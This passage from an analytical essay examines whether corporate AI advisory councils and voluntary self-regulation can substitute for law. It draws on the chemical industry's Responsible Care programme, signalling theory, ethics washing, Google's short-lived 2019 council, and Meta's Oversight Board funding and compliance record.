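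*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. An outside check may do little if the code itself demands little. King and Lenox had argued that the outsiders must be well informed and that bad reports must lead to penalties. Penalties were possible in nuclear power, where a government regulator backed the industry's own body.

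Membership did bring a reward from officials. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace safety law. They found that members received fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly gentler ones. Planned inspections are the more informative measure because they aren't triggered by a recent event at the plant. The total chance of an inspection didn't fall, and if members had fewer accidents, inspectors had some reason to inspect them less. Even so, a voluntary programme can soften the enforcement of an existing law as well as head off a new one.

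### Whether a council could stand in for an AI law

Responsible Care gave its members written codes and covered a majority of the chemical industry's output. A council offers less because it only advises one company. A law sets a requirement, a way of checking compliance and a penalty. California's AB 1064 would have required safeguards that OpenAI's council could at most recommend. A council can give the public something in return for going without a law only if the company acts on its advice. In that case, the substitute for the law is the company's change in conduct, or its public promise to change.

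AI companies have a mixed record of keeping such promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments about safety, security and public trust, using 30 indicators and public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company earned about half the available points, though some may have kept promises without leaving public evidence. If a company delivers only half of a measure worth 9, the public gets 4.5 and would have done better with the law.

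The lack of an outside check matters for AI too. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways to govern AI models while people are using them, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the mechanisms it considers can't work under self-regulation, because each needs a trusted third party to vouch for what the companies report. Self-regulation's only advantage is in keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that overseers can monitor it. Council members are outsiders, but they can't vouch for anything either unless the company opens its records to them.

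In this model, a council can head off a law if the people who might demand one think the council is a good substitute, even if it isn't. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict environmental rules.

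Malhotra (2019) describes how this worked for plastic packaging. The experimenters asked people whether they supported strict measures such as a ban, described a voluntary scheme, and asked again. The scheme was either deep (70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all companies or only half joined it. In simulations based on the answers, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 4% when the whole industry adopted a deep scheme, and 16% when it adopted a shallow one. The share of companies taking part mattered more than the depth of the scheme.

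A council at one company is about as narrow as a scheme can be, so on this evidence it should do little to reduce demand for a law. Councils at every leading company might reduce it much more, even if none of them changed anything. But the evidence comes from survey questions about packaging, and legislators with grieving parents in the hearing room may react differently. California's legislature passed AB 1064 after OpenAI had publicised its council, and the governor then vetoed the bill.

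*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries surveyed, although Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Trust in technology firms had no significant link with support for regulation. An earlier survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to want strong regulation, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was. A council that reassured people about the company might therefore weaken demand for a law only if it also made the product seem safer.

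### Why a company might want both a council and a law

Some of the companies that create councils also ask for regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. This seems inconsistent with the idea that councils exist only to prevent laws, but there are several possible explanations.

The simplest reason a company might want regulation is competition. Suppose a company spends 3 on safeguards and loses another 5 in sales to rivals that don't bother. A law that costs every company 6 would then be cheaper for it than acting alone, which costs 8. Such a company could sincerely want both advice on making its product safer and a law that forces its rivals to do the same.

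Reputation works in a similar way. As the chemical industry discovered after Bhopal, one company's disaster can turn the public against the whole industry, and the careful companies can't easily discipline the rest. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors may impose on one another. A government doesn't face that restriction, so a company that worries about its competitors' conduct has good reason to prefer a regulator to another voluntary code.

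A less flattering possibility is that a mild law can pre-empt a strict one. In the worked example, the company might support a weak law that costs it 5 and gives the public 9 with little campaigning. The voluntary measure would cost it only 3, but people may not trust it to last. With the weak law in place, they would have little reason to spend 4 fighting for the stronger version, and legislators who have just passed one bill are seldom eager to start another.

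Or the request may be little more than talk. Calling for regulation in general is easy when no bill is close to passing. A sincere company will support a particular bill with real penalties, and keep supporting it as the vote approaches. Little more than two years after Altman's appeal, Bauer-Kahan's office accused OpenAI of lobbying against AB 1064. Even if the accusation is right, the two positions are compatible, because a company can want federal licensing for powerful models and oppose a state's rules for chatbots. They fit an attempt to shape the law better than a wish to avoid all regulation. A council could also help with this, since its members can give legislators ideas and, if they agree with the company, expert support for its preferred version.

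## What a council tells outsiders: signals and ethics washing

People who accept a council in place of a law usually take it as evidence that the company is careful. They can't watch the company make its decisions, so they rely on what it announces. The council is evidence of care only if a careless company would have been less likely to set up the same one.

### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence worked out the general problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't tell in advance which applicants will work well, but it can see who has a degree. Suppose able people find it easier to get a degree. If the extra pay graduates receive is worth the effort only for able people, only they will get degrees. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the courses taught nothing useful.

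The same reasoning works for councils. Call a company careful if it looks for the harm its products might do and acts on what it finds. A council is a costly signal of care if it meets this condition:

cost to a careful company < reward if outsiders believe the company is careful < cost to a careless company

Suppose the reward is 5, in the form of customers' trust and easier relations with officials. One kind of council can publish whatever its members think, and another advises in private.

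| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a council free to publish | 2 | 7 |
| Gain if outsiders believe the company | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| Cost of a private council | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain if outsiders believe the company | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

A careful company and a careless one pay about the same for a council's travel and meetings. An open council is a greater burden for the careless company because the members find more to criticise, and the company must either put up with the publicity or pay to fix the problems. Only the careful company would choose an open council, so outsiders can take one as evidence that a company is careful. Both would choose a private council, so outsiders can't use one to tell them apart.

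Outsiders who notice this won't give the full reward for a private council. If half of all companies are careful, outsiders might give each company with a private council half the reward, 2.5, which leaves it a gain of 2. A company with no council would look worse and might get nothing. Every company then has a reason to set up a private council, even though having one doesn't show that a company is careful.

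In this example, a careful company gains 3 from an open council and 2 from a private one, so outsiders might be suspicious of a company that keeps its council private. But the company may simply fear lawsuits, because plaintiffs can use a council's written warnings even against a company that usually behaves well. If that risk raises the careful company's cost of an open council from 2 to 4, its gain falls to 1, and it will choose a private council too.

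A large reward can also spoil the signal. Just after a scandal, a reputation for care might be worth 8. The careless company would then gain 1 by accepting an open council, so both kinds of company would have one. An open council founded during a scandal is therefore weaker evidence of care than one founded in a quiet year. The public may still benefit if the careless company spends part of its 7 on fixing what the members find.

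Outsiders can learn little about whether a company is careful from its council's expense alone. Famous members and a lavish launch might cost 4, but a careful company and a careless one would both pay that and still gain 1. For the council to distinguish them, it has to cost the careless company more.

### How far a council should shift a belief

Some careful companies never think of creating a council, and some careless ones create one anyway. So what outsiders can infer from a council depends on how much more common councils are among careful companies than among careless ones.

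Suppose there are 200 AI companies, half of them careful and half careless, and that 90% of the careful ones and 70% of the careless ones have councils. Of the 160 companies with councils, 90 are careful, or about 56%. An outsider who learns only that a company has a council would therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to about 56%.

Not having a council is more informative than having one. Of the 40 companies without one, 10 are careful, so the chance that such a company is careful falls to 25%. This gives a careless company another reason to have a council, since it gains little admiration but avoids a good deal of suspicion.

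Outsiders can learn much more from a council's terms than from its existence. Suppose 90 careful companies and 70 careless ones have councils, and 60% of the careful companies but only 10% of the careless ones publish the members' recommendations. Then 54 careful companies and 7 careless ones publish, so a company that publishes has about an 89% chance of being careful.

Nobody has measured these percentages for AI companies. Careless companies could even be more likely than careful ones to have councils, since those with the most to hide may be the keenest to look responsible. In the chemical industry, King and Lenox found that companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to join Responsible Care. If 90% of careless companies and 70% of careful ones had councils, learning that a company had one would lower the chance that it was careful from 50% to about 44%.

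### Ethics washing and decoupling

Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when its council improves its reputation and nothing else. The term means using the outward forms of ethical concern to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) traces it to a May 2018 talk by the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden. Wagner complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to law, making it the new "industry self-regulation". At one conference, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for DeepMind having received 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

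The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger puts more weight on delay. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, he uses "ethics washing" to describe companies taking part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws. While the debate lasts, they can carry on as before.

Metzinger had seen such a debate from inside, as one of 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed to write ethics guidelines for AI, which came out in April 2019. Although this was a government panel, 26 of its members came from companies or their lobby groups, and only four were specialists in ethics. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

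Industry members objected to the term "red lines", and the final text dropped both it and "non-negotiable". Bietti (2021), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, cites research that quotes corporate participants as insisting that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". Klöver and Fanta report that the group had suspended its discussion of laws the previous November for fear of finishing the guidelines late, which supports Metzinger's point about delay. The European Union eventually banned some kinds of social scoring in its AI Act, which became law in 2024. In an article that Haggstrom (2019) quotes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he wasn't proud of, but the best in the world on the subject.

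The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described "decoupling" in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). It doesn't require anyone to plan a deception. Organisations often adopt a department, policy or committee because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have one. Following it strictly might get in the way of the work, so managers keep it but let everyday decisions go on without it. They avoid inspecting closely whether it does anything, and everyone assumes in good faith that it does. Outsiders reward the organisation for having it, and courts sometimes accept it as evidence of good conduct.

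Hoffmann and Flöther (2024), in *Why business adoption of quantum and AI technology must be ethical*, write that in companies that practise "ethics by committee", the managers who argued for a committee may later make their decisions with little or no regard to its work. This can happen even when a council's founders were sincere, for example because the product team has a deadline and the next council meeting is two months away.

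### The argument, premise by premise

Showing that a company is ethics washing requires separate evidence for each of five premises, but people who make the accusation often point only to a weak council.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The company gains if outsiders think it is careful | The company cites the council to officials, customers or courts |
| A careless company could afford the same council | The council's terms: what members see, what they may publish, how long they serve |
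| The council doesn't change the conduct that critics complain about | Dated advice set beside later decisions, or a comparison with similar companies that have no council |
| Outsiders ease their pressure because of the council | Polls, abandoned campaigns or stalled bills, with some reason to think the council made the difference |
| The company intended this | Internal messages, or a record of the questions it refused to put to the council |

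Critics' best evidence about a council is its terms, because companies publish at least some of them. Weak terms don't show that a council changes nothing, though critics tend to conclude this. Members of a private council may speak more frankly and persuade the company to drop a bad idea, even though the council is a poor signal to outsiders. An open council may be an excellent signal and still change nothing if the company was already careful.

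OpenAI says that experts who later joined its well-being council shaped the tone of its alerts to parents. If so, their advice changed the product, and the premise that the council changes nothing is too strong. But the Raine family and others were complaining about a chatbot that flattered and befriended vulnerable people, and better alerts don't change that behavior. Bietti makes the same point about face recognition. A company's ethicists may help correct an algorithm that misidentifies Black people, but they do only part of the job if they can't ask whether the police should use it at all.

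If a company's intentions were good but the other four premises hold, the case looks more like decoupling than ethics washing, though the public is no better off. Bietti thinks it unhelpful to dwell on the motives of the people who serve on such bodies, and worries more about how the bodies affect public debate. A council can create what Bietti calls a "legitimacy buffer" by making a policy that people used to object to seem acceptable. It can also draw attention to small procedural fixes and away from whether the company should have the product.

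If outsiders do not ease their pressure, the company has attempted ethics washing and failed. The packaging experiments suggest that such failures may be common when only one company has a council.

Bietti also uses the term "ethics bashing" to criticise people who go too far the other way, by dismissing all ethical argument as public relations or treating ethics and law as rivals. Anyone who calls a company's council a sham is making a moral argument, so they can hardly think moral arguments useless. Still, Bietti concludes that most companies' ethics work is a façade.

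### Google's council of 2019

The best-known failure of an external expert council began with a dispute at Google in 2018. Thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a programme in which Google supplied AI to the US military to analyse drone footage. Google dropped the contract, and in June it published a set of AI principles.

On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to consider hard questions that arose under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

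The eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- De Kai, a computer scientist in Hong Kong who works on language technology
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
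- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, who later ran the CIA

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), Google's council had no set agenda and could not veto projects, but Walker said its reports "will help keep us honest". Its members were to work unpaid. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) adds that Google never made clear whom the council would report to or which executives would act on its advice.

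Google did have a use for its council, ATEAC. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalls that the members were going to spend their whole first meeting "stress testing" a proposed policy on face recognition. Google told her it had looked for people who knew things its staff didn't, would say exactly what they thought, and would also listen. It wanted them to differ from one another as much as possible.

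Critics immediately objected to two members. Gibbens had managed engineering for the Global Hawk, a military drone, according to the biographies Google (2019) released, and the company had recently been through the Maven protests. James drew far more anger. Under her, the Heritage Foundation opposed limits on carbon emissions and legal protections for gay and transgender people, and took a hard line on immigration. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) suggested that Google may have chosen the two to appease its critics on the right. Around the time of the announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump, who tweeted afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness".

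Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying it wasn't the right forum for him. On 1 April, Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. By that evening 855 colleagues had signed it, and eventually nearly 2,500 did. Floridi said he hadn't known who the other members would be. He backed the campaign against James but stayed, arguing that he should try to make a difference before resigning.

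Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) quotes the company's explanation that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

Google never formed a comparable public council to replace it. Employees had pushed Google to close the council, but their own position was also weak. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, said the company had fired her after she criticised it in an email to colleagues. Google said she had resigned. She had also been in a dispute with her managers over a research paper they didn't want published. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that more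 than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, signed a letter supporting her within days. Google did not bring her back, and two months later it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with her.

### What the failure signalled

Many observers took the collapse as proof that the council had been for show. O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that Wagner described it as ethics washing, but also quotes people who disagreed. Bryson didn't believe that Google only wanted "a poster on a wall", and thought the company had a real concern about liability. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called the idea "a positive step rather than a fig leaf" before any such council could prove itself.

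The protest is weak evidence of whether Google was careful. The council badly embarrassed the company, but because of whom it had invited. A careful company that invited the same members would probably have met the same protest, and a careless one that invited eight uncontroversial professors would have met none. By Spence's test, embarrassment of this kind doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

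Google's response to the protest is more informative, because closing the council suggests that Google valued the advice less than an end to the quarrel. It could have kept all the members and defended its choice, replaced James, or continued to consult the others on face recognition after closing the council. Bryson had waited to see whether Google would defend its choice of members or correct it, and concluded that the company had no process for doing either.

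But each alternative would have hurt Google too. Removing James would have angered conservatives who already accused Google of bias, and keeping her would have prolonged the staff protests. Google may also have kept consulting some of the experts privately. The closure is therefore modest evidence that Google didn't care much about this council, and weaker evidence about how much it cared about safety.

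The council's terms were better evidence, and outsiders could read them from the first day. Google had appointed the members only for 2019, and nothing in its announcement prevented it from closing the council sooner. When it did, it added a note to the top of the announcement. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, said that four meetings a year were unlikely to change how products developed. Wagner had argued the year before that serious schemes must, among other things, involve outsiders early, have independent oversight and be open about the reasons for decisions. Google brought in its council nine months after settling its principles, gave it no oversight power, and promised only a summary of its discussions.

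The council was badly designed as a signal, but it might still have given Google useful advice and influenced the company. Bryson thinks it would have tested the face-recognition policy well, and might even have reached a consensus that Google could act on.

Other companies could learn from Google's experience to choose members nobody will object to. That makes the launch safer, but it may also keep out the forceful people Google said it wanted.

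### Can an insincere promise bind a company?

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen take a more hopeful view of empty promises. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), they argue that a company's talk of social responsibility can do good even when its conduct falls short. By announcing an ideal, a company raises expectations among its staff, customers and critics, who can then use its own words to demand that it improve. Even if executives don't mean what they say, the risk of looking like hypocrites may push them to live up to it.

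This partly happened at Google. The employees who opposed James appealed to values the company already claimed to hold, arguing in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* that her appointment "directly contravenes Google's stated values". Google ended the council within days, but it isn't obvious that any product became safer. Gebru's supporters could make a similar charge of hypocrisy in 2020, but Google did not give way.

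This example shows when a charge of hypocrisy should succeed. Suppose a company gains 4 from a harmful practice and loses 3 from ordinary criticism of it. The company will continue, because it still comes out 1 ahead. If it has publicly promised not to do this, the charge of hypocrisy adds a loss of 2, which leaves it 1 behind, so it stops. But the company may be able to withdraw the promise at a loss of 0.5. It would then face only the ordinary criticism and come out 0.5 ahead, so it would drop the promise and keep the practice.

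Google's 2018 AI principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. It may have usefully restrained the company for more than six years, but it didn't stop Google from dropping it when the company wanted to.

Vague promises restrain companies even less. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told MIT Technology Review that Google's principles were so flexible that the company wouldn't have to give up any long-term plan for growth. A company can't break a promise that allows every course of action. Outsiders also have to be able to see when a promise is broken. Wagner noticed this problem in the European Commission's approach, which hinted at stricter rules if voluntary ethics failed. The Commission would have reason to act only after companies had violated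 the principles often and in public.

Under its Responsible Care program, the chemical industry answered its critics with outside certification, which had no clear effect on emissions. This suggests that exposure works slowly and may change the form of companies' promises more than their conduct.

A council can expose a company to the same charge because reporters can ask whether the company followed its experts' advice, as the dispute over OpenAI's "adult mode" illustrates. The risk depends on what the company has promised to do with the advice. When Google's council collapsed, Kelsey Piper of Vox proposed that a better board would publish specific recommendations and that Google would say whether it had followed them, and why (quoted by Boing Boing in *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee*, 2019). If a company makes this promise and then quietly ignores its council,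 anyone can see that it broke its word. OpenAI's promise about its own council is much looser, so critics would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it.

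## What makes a council independent

A council is independent to the degree that its members can reach and voice conclusions the company dislikes without losing their seats, their fees or their contacts among the staff. A member who expects to lose any of these over a harsh opinion has a reason to soften it, even if nobody at the company threatens them. A company's promise to listen to its experts is also worth more if they can complain when it doesn't. Outsiders can check the arrangements that protect members, though they can't see how freely the members think.

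### Five tests

| Test | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members? | The company picks them and can drop them whenever it likes | Members choose their successors, serve fixed terms and lose their seats only for misconduct |
| Who pays them? | The company pays a fee that it can stop or reduce | The company pays several years' money in advance to a trust and can't take it back |
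| What information do they get? | Whatever the company decides to present | Any documents and staff they ask for, unless a short written list of exceptions applies |
| May they speak publicly? | Only with the company's permission | Yes, except about personal data and real trade secrets |
| What must the company do with their advice? | Nothing | Answer each recommendation in public, with reasons, by a deadline |

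A company rarely needs to dismiss a critic from its council. If seats last a year, it can decline to renew the critic's, and the departure will look routine. Pay can also limit independence, and how easily the company can stop a fee may matter more than the fee's size. A member might feel freer to criticize the company with $50,000 already held in a trust than with $10,000 that the company reconsiders every year.

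Members who see only a company's slides may be free to criticise it but not know what to criticise. A right to speak publicly matters even if members seldom use it, because managers then have to consider how ignoring the advice would look. The last test, whether the company must reply in public, concerns its conduct more than the members' freedom. It belongs here because a company that has to reply can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion by saying nothing.

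A council can't make up for failing one test by doing well on the others. Secure, well-paid members can say little of use without information, and well-informed members who aren't allowed to publish depend on the company's goodwill.

### What a sponsor's money does

The best evidence that funding sways experts comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, covers 75 papers that compared drug and medical-device studies by who had paid for them. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

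The company-funded studies did no worse on the usual checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. Much of the bias probably enters through choices those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of a competing drug, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that look likely to succeed. Council members also don't run drug trials, so the figures don't show how far a fee would shift their advice. But the findings suggest that a sponsor can get favourable answers from competent researchers by choosing the questions, as cigarette makers did through their scientific board. A company that sets its council's agenda could do the same.

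Outside bodies set up to judge AI companies can face this problem too. Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews media for children, launched its Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Google safety chief warns AI could harm children more than social media*, the institute's backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Its first executive director, Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team, plans to write standards for AI products similar to car crash tests. Two of the companies whose products the institute would test therefore have financial ties to it.

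Having several backers makes it easier for the institute to lose one, but AI companies share an interest in lenient standards. Siegel criticized Anthropic and OpenAI in the week he announced the job, saying they could do more to keep under-age children off their chatbots. The institute's first published test results will be better evidence of its independence, especially if a backer's product does badly.

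### The choices in designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the task into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, way of making decisions and resources. It defines an ethics board as any group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which includes staff committees such as Microsoft's Aether as well as panels of outsiders. The paper draws on past cases and related research, and doesn't measure which designs work.

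A board could be responsible for advising the directors, overseeing the release of models and research, helping assess particular risks, reviewing the company's overall risk management, interpreting its ethical principles, or hearing from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider a release one of the best times to intervene, because the company can still fix a fault or hold the model back. Helping with risk assessments could backfire if the company's own teams then checked less carefully. Hearing from whistleblowers would give members information that management doesn't control, but a board that handled a report badly could make things worse for the employee.

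An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, while an internal board is part of the company. The contract can make an external board's decisions binding, and its members can put the public's interests ahead of the company's. But they take longer to learn how the company works, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment. An internal board gets information faster but, like Microsoft's Aether committee, lasts only as long as managers want it.

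Members of an advisory council have an outsider's limited view of the company. If the council has no legal existence of its own, the company can also close it as easily as a staff committee, as Google did with its external council in 2019.

**Membership.** Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board choose its own later members, because otherwise the company can change the board's direction. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for a decision a member has made. Most of the boards they looked at had 10 to 20 members. A bigger board can handle more cases and include more kinds of people, but has more trouble agreeing. A single conflict of interest matters more on a small board.

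Paid members may also be less independent because they have a fee to lose, but Schuett and colleagues think unpaid membership suits only boards that ask for little time. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board had two official meetings a year, which is too few to examine a company closely. Members who spend half the week on the work can do that, but they may come to depend on the income.

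Procedural rules can keep a board from acting. If a board needs a large majority to adopt a decision, it will tend to do nothing, and if only the company can call an extra meeting, the board can't respond to an emergency. If the company ignores a binding decision, the worst legal consequence is a claim for breach of contract. A board without binding powers can publish its advice, or its members can resign, as most of Axon's did in 2022.

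A company that supplies all of a board's information can leave things out, delay them or hide them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues advise members to check several sources against each other, including staff they trust, internal auditors and outside firms. Members could also sit in on project meetings, though they might become less independent if they made friends there.

The hardest trade-off is between distance from the company and access to its secrets. Suppose a new model is good at finding security holes in software. The safety team can show the test results to an internal committee that afternoon. Lawyers will want outside experts to sign a confidentiality agreement first, and managers may show them less if they are free to publish. A company can reduce the conflict by requiring members to keep the test results secret but letting them publish their advice and say whether the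 company took it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to the strong arrangements than any AI company's council. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations are only advice, so on policy it works much like a council.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, whose trustees run a separate company that employs the Board's staff and holds the members' contracts. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), Meta appoints the trustees, and it also chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the first members. The members now choose new members, whom the trustees formally appoint. Under the Board's June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), members can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a ruling.

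Co-chairs have less protection. The trustees and the other co-chairs can remove a co-chair from the post without a Board vote, although that person remains an ordinary member.

Oversight Board members' pay can't depend on how they rule, and Meta can't take back money it has put into the Board's trust, but it can put in less next time. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028, and that staff expected layoffs.

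At the end of May, Oversight Board co-chair Carozza announced in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING* that new money would keep the Board running through 2028. CNA reported in *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* that the amount was $13 million, and that in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, cited a report that the Board had received only half of the money for 2028.

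The Board had sharply criticised Meta a year before the reported cuts, but that doesn't show that the cuts were a punishment. Platformer linked them to Meta's need to pay for AI infrastructure and its shift towards automated moderation. A trust like this protects members against retaliation during a funding period, but much less when the funding is up for renewal.

**Information.** Meta has to give the Board basic information about each case, such as the post and the policy reasons for Meta's decision. The Board can ask for more, but Meta may refuse if it decides the information isn't "reasonably required". It may also refuse on other grounds, including legal privilege, privacy, safety and technical difficulty. After Meta mistakenly removed posts about abortion, the Board recommended that Meta regularly publish the data it uses to judge the accuracy of its enforcement. Meta had not provided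 the data when the Board published *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of five years of work. In that review, the Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

**Speech.** The Oversight Board publishes its rulings with reasons, and Meta may change the text only to protect people's privacy. Individual members have less freedom because they must keep deliberations confidential and refer press requests about the Board's work to its executive director. Collectively, they can be blunt. In October 2026, five months after the new funding, the Board's co-chairs (Oversight Board, 2026) criticised "recurring enforcement failures" in how Meta handles elections. They complained about the removal of an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, and about restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president,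 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

Meta must carry out an Oversight Board ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It applies the ruling to identical posts in a similar context only if it decides that this is technically feasible. It must respond publicly to each of the board's recommendations within 60 days, but it may reject them.

In 2024, people and Meta sent the Board 558,235 appeals, and it issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of these, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board uses when Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed itself. The binding power therefore settled at most 34 live disagreements that year. The Board has more chance of affecting other users through its recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows what had happened to them by 18 August 2025:

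| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it, or already did, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its answer or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The Board's headline figure was 74%, roughly the sum of the first four rows. Published evidence existed for only 34%. In December 2025 the Board wrote that Meta had "implemented" 75% of its recommendations. The verified share is very unlikely to have doubled in four months, so the later figure probably also counts work in progress and claims that Meta hasn't proved.

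Meta counts its own compliance more generously still. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, but exploring a recommendation doesn't commit Meta to carrying it out. According to its *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta also counts a recommendation as "complete" if it agreed to only part of it and did that part. Of the 89 recommendations tracked in an appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term.

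Meta and the Board can disagree about whether Meta has carried out a recommendation. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and to publish data on the results. In June 2025, Meta said it had carried out the recommendation by creating an eight-part framework. In October 2026, the Board's co-chairs still complained that Meta had no public measures of whether its enforcement worked.

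The Board has had successes. Meta had been removing more posts over the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", than over any other single word. The Board recommended narrowing the rule, and Meta largely did so. The Board's data team then found that the daily number of posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The analysis had no comparison group, so events in the news may explain some of the rise.

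### What the Board can't reach

The Board's bylaws exclude content on WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram's private messages, and Facebook's marketplace and dating service. People can appeal decisions about individual posts, photos, videos and comments, and the Board planned to begin reviewing disabled accounts in 2026. This scope leaves out some of the questions that matter most at an AI company, such as those about private conversations with a chatbot. In 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to The Straits Times.

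Meta also makes major policy changes without asking the Board. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. A co-chair said the changes came as a surprise. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*, a coalition of more than 250 campaigners and organisations asked the members to resign together. They stayed, and in April the Board publicly rebuked Meta for acting "hastily".

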